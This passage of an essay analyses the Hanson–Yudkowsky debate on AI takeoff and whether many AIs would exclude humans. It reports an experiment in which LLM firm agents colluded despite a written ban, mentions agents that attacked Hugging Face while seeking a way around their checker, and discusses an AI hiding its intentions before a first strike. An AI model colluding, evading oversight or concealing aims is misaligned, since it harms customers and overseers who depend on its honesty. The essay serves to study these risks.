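| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with the ban in its instructions (its score fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (its score rose from 2.93 to 3.60). The enforced ban reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

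Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for when a penalty should be enough. If *p* is the chance that the regulator acts, *S* is the cost of the penalty and *G* is the extra profit from colluding, then a firm that cares only about money will comply when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

In the example above, *G* is about $356 a round. A fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800 is $630. If the fine applies for one round, the regulator has to catch the firm at least 56% of the time. If the fine takes the whole profit, catching the firm 20% of the time is enough. When *p* is close to zero, hardly any fine will work, so an AI that can escape detection needs some other reason to obey.

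Giving the agents rules to read was not enough to make them comply. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A society of AIs that behaved like this would need a constantly active regulator.

The experiment doesn't show that the fines alone made the difference. Under the enforced ban, the models also got a notice every round with their current status and advice to produce a wider range of goods. The program checked for specialisation and dominance, and the researchers measured success by the same two criteria, so a firm that found some other way to collude might have scored well. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to adapt their behaviour to fixed thresholds. They measured how the firms divided the market but not how much customers paid.

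The failure of the written ban is weak evidence against law-following AI. The models had one instruction to maximise profit and another not to collude, and their developers had not trained them specifically to put the law first. They were also small, fast models from 2025, and more capable ones might understand the ban better or get around it more skilfully. The result does show that a developer cannot rely on adding a paragraph of law to an AI's instructions.

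The customers in this market were in some ways like the humans in Yudkowsky's argument. They took no part in the game and could not retaliate, and the firms colluded severely in half of the ungoverned runs, which would normally hurt customers. In the enforced version, selfish agents mostly stopped colluding, as Hanson would expect under a working legal order. But the researchers built and ran the regulator, and the agents could not bribe it, vote it out or switch it off. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts had the same kind of outside protection. In the future Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, AIs would eventually run the courts themselves, and the two disagreed about what the AIs would do then. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for a way around their own checker.

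## How the coordination assumptions change the estimate of takeover risk

Hanson thought it very unlikely that one AI would suddenly overpower everyone. Even if he was right, a takeover of any kind is unlikely only if the many AIs he expected instead would also keep humans under the law's protection. The table covers both kinds of takeoff, with and without that protection.

| | AIs depend on law they share with humans | AIs can manage without that law |
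|---|---|---|
| **Local takeoff** | Takeover is unlikely for as long as the leading AI needs other people and could lose a fight with them. | Takeover is likely unless the AI's goals favour humans. Yudkowsky mainly expected this. |
| **Distributed takeoff** | Exclusion is unlikely, and humans live on their property. Hanson expected this. | Exclusion is likely, even though no single AI rules. Yudkowsky expected this if Hanson was right about locality. |

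The two men disagreed about both questions, so even if Hanson had won the argument about locality, Yudkowsky would still have expected humans to lose everything, but to many AIs instead of one.

In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011) hardly disagreed about what an AI could do once it was far enough ahead. An audience member asked whether the owner of a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could use it to take over the world. Hanson had no doubt of it. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether an object that size would be enough, and Hanson said it probably would.

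It is less clear how long a leading AI would need other people. A group that writes better software still buys its chips and electricity from someone else. Yudkowsky thought molecular nanotechnology could end this dependence, because one site could make everything it needed, including its own solar cells. Hanson replied that production does not automatically become more local as technology improves. A processing plant's output grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. If large plants and distant suppliers remained cheaper, a leading AI would have a reason to keep trading longer.

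### Adding up the risk

The chance of a takeover can be written as a sum:

*risk* = *P*(local) × *P*(takeover if local) + *P*(distributed) × *P*(exclusion if distributed)

*P* stands for probability. The formula assumes that advanced AI arrives and that its takeoff is either local or distributed, so *P*(local) and *P*(distributed) add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that local takeoff has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to takeover 90% of the time. It then adds 0.9 percentage points to the total risk. Distributed takeoff has the remaining 99% chance. The total risk is about 2% if distributed takeoff leads to exclusion 1% of the time, and about 50% if it does so half the time.

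The next table keeps the 90% and varies the other numbers, which are also invented.

| *P*(exclusion if distributed) | Risk if *P*(local) is 1% | Risk if *P*(local) is 10% | Risk if *P*(local) is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 45.5% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 54% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Doubting local takeoff is reassuring only to people who also think exclusion is unlikely. If exclusion has a 1% chance, lowering the estimate of local takeoff from 10% to 1% cuts the total risk by about four-fifths. The same change only takes the total from 54% to about 50% if exclusion has a 50% chance.

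If exclusion were more than 90% likely, a distributed takeoff would be the more dangerous kind. Yudkowsky leaned this way at Jane Street. He said he would prefer AI projects to keep more secrets, because secrecy favours local concentrations of intelligence, "which makes me feel slightly better about the outcome". He hoped one careful project would get ahead and build a Friendly AI.

Hanson's figure of under 1% cannot simply replace *P*(local) in the formula, because it covered only a hand-coded AI that overpowers everyone without warning. A takeoff could still be local if it lasted two years in plain view or began with brain emulations. At Jane Street, Hanson volunteered emulation as the concrete scenario that best fit Yudkowsky's concerns. An emulation that is almost right does not work at all, so the first team to get it right could pull ahead suddenly if computers were already cheap. Hanson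 thought this relatively unlikely but gave no number.

The chance of exclusion also depends on how long the AIs have to bring it about. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, but passes 50% after about 700 years. If AIs lived a thousand times faster than people, and the risk depended on the time they experienced, it would pass 50% in about eight calendar months. Someone could consistently expect exclusion to be very unlikely in the first few years and likely in the end.

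The formula also leaves out lawful losses of control, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a full estimate would need another term.

### What they argued about at Jane Street

The Jane Street debate was about locality. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, so about twenty people had stopped taking a side. Hanson did not make much of his win, since he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

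The audience voted on whether a first mover would dominate, not on whether humans would be safe. Hanson's side would still have been correct if a thousand evenly matched AIs one day robbed every human on Earth, because no AI would have dominated the others.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed trade mainly as a way for AI projects to exchange innovations. Hanson argued that useful discoveries leak. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows its employees will leave and take secrets with them, and it accepts this because it will learn other companies' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky did not count this as deliberate trade. He couldn't think of, say, three leading trading firms that shared all their innovations only with one another. He asked whether any industry had a group that shared its discoveries and could punish a member who used them without contributing. Hanson did not name one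 and returned to leaks, which don't require such an agreement.

Yudkowsky's doubts about cooperation between AI projects seem to conflict with his expectation that AIs would easily agree to exclude humans. His argument that one project would get ahead assumes that projects cooperate badly, but he also argued that humans would lose even if no project got ahead, which assumes that AIs cooperate well. The two views are compatible if AIs can check each other's promises in ways that human firms can't. But if AIs learned to make reliable agreements before any of them got ahead, they could agree to share innovations, which would make a local takeoff less likely. They could also later make agreements to act against humans.

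He also objected to arguing that something will happen because it would benefit everybody. By that reasoning, he said, wars should never happen, because both sides could always do better by not fighting. The objection is fair when applied to Hanson's hopes for peace between humans and AIs, and it applies equally to peace among the AIs, unless they are much better than people at finding and keeping such bargains.

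Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed how quickly a better competitor takes over a market. Yudkowsky recalled an analysis by Shulman suggesting that whoever had ems 10% faster than everyone else's would soon control the whole market. He then mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worse ones took ten years to go out of business. When Hanson said that a 10% advantage in one thing is seldom decisive, Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in real life, "but only because the market is inefficient". If AIs resemble the perfectly informed agents of economic models, as both men had suggested in 2008, small advantages might matter more in their markets than in ours.

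The audience came closest to raising exclusion when someone asked whether one computer could develop social skills and persuade the others to start a revolution. Hanson answered that most software is "quite socially compliant". He contrasted it with a chimpanzee, which might do a task well for a couple of hours and then smash everything at some point in the next week, something software seldom does. He thought people would be relatively safe if they went on building such software, and he wouldn't want to buy the other kind. Yudkowsky said only "No comment", and the audience laughed.

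This answer is quite different from Hanson's 2008 argument about law, which held that AIs with conflicting aims would spare humans because they feared each other. In this answer, humans are safe because customers reject disobedient software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that a leading developer can train software that is useful but not reliably compliant. Customers may still punish a developer for this, but only if they find out in time and can do without the product. If software did obey its owners in everything, a government might use it to seize control, as Shulman had warned about obedient ems.

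In his closing statement, Yudkowsky listed some issues that "we did not get into at all", including whether a nonlocal takeoff might still be bad for humans, since people with biological brains would be left behind. Hanson closed by repeating that he found a sudden local takeover improbable and that other disruptive scenarios deserved more attention. Neither man had discussed whether the AIs' law would cover humans.

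### Hanson's retrospects

Hanson summarised his position four days later in a post called "Debating Yudkowsky". He thought the key issue was whether AI researchers still had a few large, powerful insights into the architecture of thinking to discover, and he gave five reasons to doubt it. For example, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods more vigorously.

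In the same post, Hanson explained that he did not count the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code over biological brains because every competing AI team would have them, so they could not put one team ahead. This is a good reason to ignore them when asking which AI team will win a race, but all AIs would have these advantages over humans. By setting them aside, Hanson limited the post to the chance of local takeoff.

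Yudkowsky complained that Hanson relied on one favourite analogy, with the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied in a February 2013 post, "Foom Debate, Again", that he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as useful but weak evidence about the next great change. Each had spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seemed to be due mainly to better ways of sharing innovations.

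According to Sotala's summary, invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in the places Hanson cited, and the rest came from locals who had learned to farm fast enough to survive. The rise of humans went much worse for their rivals. At Jane Street, Hanson explained that humans displaced other species because they and those species had little way to help each other or share technology.

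If this explanation is right, the trend towards equality is little comfort to unmodified humans. AIs might be able to copy each other's improvements, as the locals copied farming, but human brains can't copy them. Humans living among AIs would be more like the species that early humans displaced, except that they would own property that the AIs' institutions might recognise. The historical pattern therefore supports Hanson's view that the AIs would stay close to one another, but human safety still depends on his argument about law.

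### How the 2013 book treated exclusion

Sotala's January 2013 summary for the e-book covers the 2008 exchange over exclusion in a few paragraphs near the end. Sotala includes Hanson's remark that most economists would disagree with Yudkowsky about how people solve coordination problems, then moves on to Yudkowsky's complaints about economic models without resolving the question of exclusion.

Elsewhere, Sotala cited an argument by the engineer John Storrs Hall that AIs would at first gain from trade with the rest of the world, but that very fast AIs might eventually trade only among themselves, excluding humans. Their growth would then far outpace humanity's.

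Sotala compared this to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *f* of the job becomes *n* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

Suppose AIs do 90% of a job a thousand times faster than people did, while people still do the other 10% at their old speed. The whole job becomes only about ten times as fast. If the AIs took over the last 10% as well, it would become a thousand times as fast, so they would have a strong reason to stop waiting for people.

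Two AIs with a dispute might also not want to wait months for a human judge, so they would probably set up a faster court of their own. This would weaken the shared institutions on which Hanson's argument depends, even though it would not rob anyone.

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky's new technical report for the e-book, deals mainly with what an AI gains by investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. It compares this process to the chain reaction described earlier, in which each neutron leads to *k* new ones on average. If *k* is below 1 for improvements in AI, progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, the world economy grows faster, but people have some chance to react. If *k* is far above 1, there is an explosion.

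The chain reaction can be spread across many AIs. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 1.2 more across all AIs, but only 0.1 of these occur in the AI that made the first one. An AI cut off from the others would soon stop improving, while the AIs as a group would keep accelerating. The report calls this a global takeoff. In the extreme version, AIs freely exchange knowledge and code, none gets far ahead, and they trade a great deal without any global coordination.

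Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff, but the rapid progress of open-source chess programs and Hanson's argument about shared standards had shifted him "significantly" towards thinking that a global one was "not completely unthinkable". He added that policy might decide between them if the outcome was finely balanced. A well-funded and careful project might then get far enough ahead to become a singleton, even in a world that would otherwise have produced many competing AIs.

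Yudkowsky argued that humans could still miss out on the gains from a global takeoff, like poor countries whose laws prevent foreign investment. AIs would get a better return from improving other AIs than from trying to improve human brains, so humans could stay poor indefinitely unless some AIs particularly wanted to help them. He thought making even some of the AIs friendly would do some good in a global takeoff, whereas the outcome of a local one would depend entirely on the winner.

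This comparison is milder than Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that AIs would cut humans out of their legal systems, because a country that attracts no investment may still keep its land. If AIs had no global coordination, they might also find it harder to agree to rob humans, and they would have a greater need for Hanson's institutions to protect them from each other. But they would not need to coordinate on everything. Many countries that agree on little else have enforced a few specific treaties.

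The report also argues that humans are unlikely to be able to restrain or punish AIs for long. Hanson could accept this, since he expected AIs to punish each other. His argument fails only if AIs would not punish each other for harming humans.

### Changes that affect both probabilities

Some ways of reducing the chance of local takeoff may raise the chance of exclusion. Sotala's summary lists fifteen factors that Hanson thought determine how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. Leaks of information reduce the winner's lead, because competitors can copy what works. Shared standards help competitors understand what has leaked. The lead is also smaller when firms need each other's products, because a winner's suppliers gain along with it. Hanson advised people who feared domination by one competitor to encourage factors like these.

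Shared standards would also make it easier for AIs to read each other's code, which could weaken the fear Hanson relied on. Dependence on suppliers more clearly helps while some suppliers are human. Once all of them are AIs, it may bind the AIs to one another without protecting anyone else. Leaks might make exclusion harder if an AI that opposed a secret plan could warn the intended victims.

The type of AI matters in a similar way. Ordinary AI software, unlike an emulation, is useful long before it reaches human level, which makes a gradual and widely shared transition more likely. But Hanson thought such software was more likely than emulations to replace human institutions wholesale. Emulations may therefore carry more risk of local takeoff, while other AIs may carry more risk of exclusion.

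In May 2015, Hanson proposed a three-year study of a world in which human-level AI arrived through the steady accumulation of software. His George Mason University proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, distinguishes "unipolar" scenarios, in which "a single actor or tight coalition dominates outcomes", from "multipolar" ones with many influential actors. Hanson planned to study a multipolar scenario.

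A thousand AIs that agreed to rob humanity might well count as a "tight coalition", even if no AI had ever got ahead of the rest. Their takeover would then be unipolar, although it followed a distributed takeoff. Researchers would miss this scenario if they estimated unipolar risk by asking only whether one AI could get far ahead of the others, or if they studied multipolar worlds on the assumption that no coalition dominates them.

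### After deep learning

About a decade after the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky replied to comments by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on AI risk, in *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*. He wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" in the 2010s than in the picture of AI progress he had given Hanson. He took this as a reminder that reality can be more extreme than the part of his forecast he was most confident in.

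The remark is about speed, so it doesn't directly bear on whether many AIs would exclude humans, or settle whether takeoff will be local. At Jane Street, an audience member asked whether a faster rise from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeoff more likely. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that it would if everything else kept its old speed. But if many companies scale up their networks at the same time, all of them can improve very quickly without any one getting far ahead. Deep learning also offers some support for Hanson's claim that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods more vigorously, although he did not predict how far this would go.

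In the same discussion, Tallinn wondered whether humans could influence an AI because they might still build a rival to it. Yudkowsky replied that a bluff would not fool a superintelligence, and that it might use nanotechnology to prepare a hidden first strike. He also saw no way for humans to verify that it would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. Other AIs might be able to verify the promise for humans, if Hanson was right that those AIs would have reasons to enforce it.

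Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might kill all humans to stop them from building a competitor. An AI could have this motive even if humans owned almost nothing worth stealing. The motive is strongest for an AI that has no rivals yet. If a thousand AIs already existed, one more would usually matter less, unless it was much more capable than the others or refused to join their agreements.

Finally, he expected a capable AI to hide its intentions while it improved its odds, perhaps from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and to act only when further delay would do it more harm than good. Outsiders would notice nothing until it attacked. A group of AIs planning to exclude humans might also wait, though a larger group would find it harder to keep the secret. Several peaceful years with AIs that respect human property would therefore be better evidence of safety if some of those AIs had had a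 good chance of taking that property and getting away with it.
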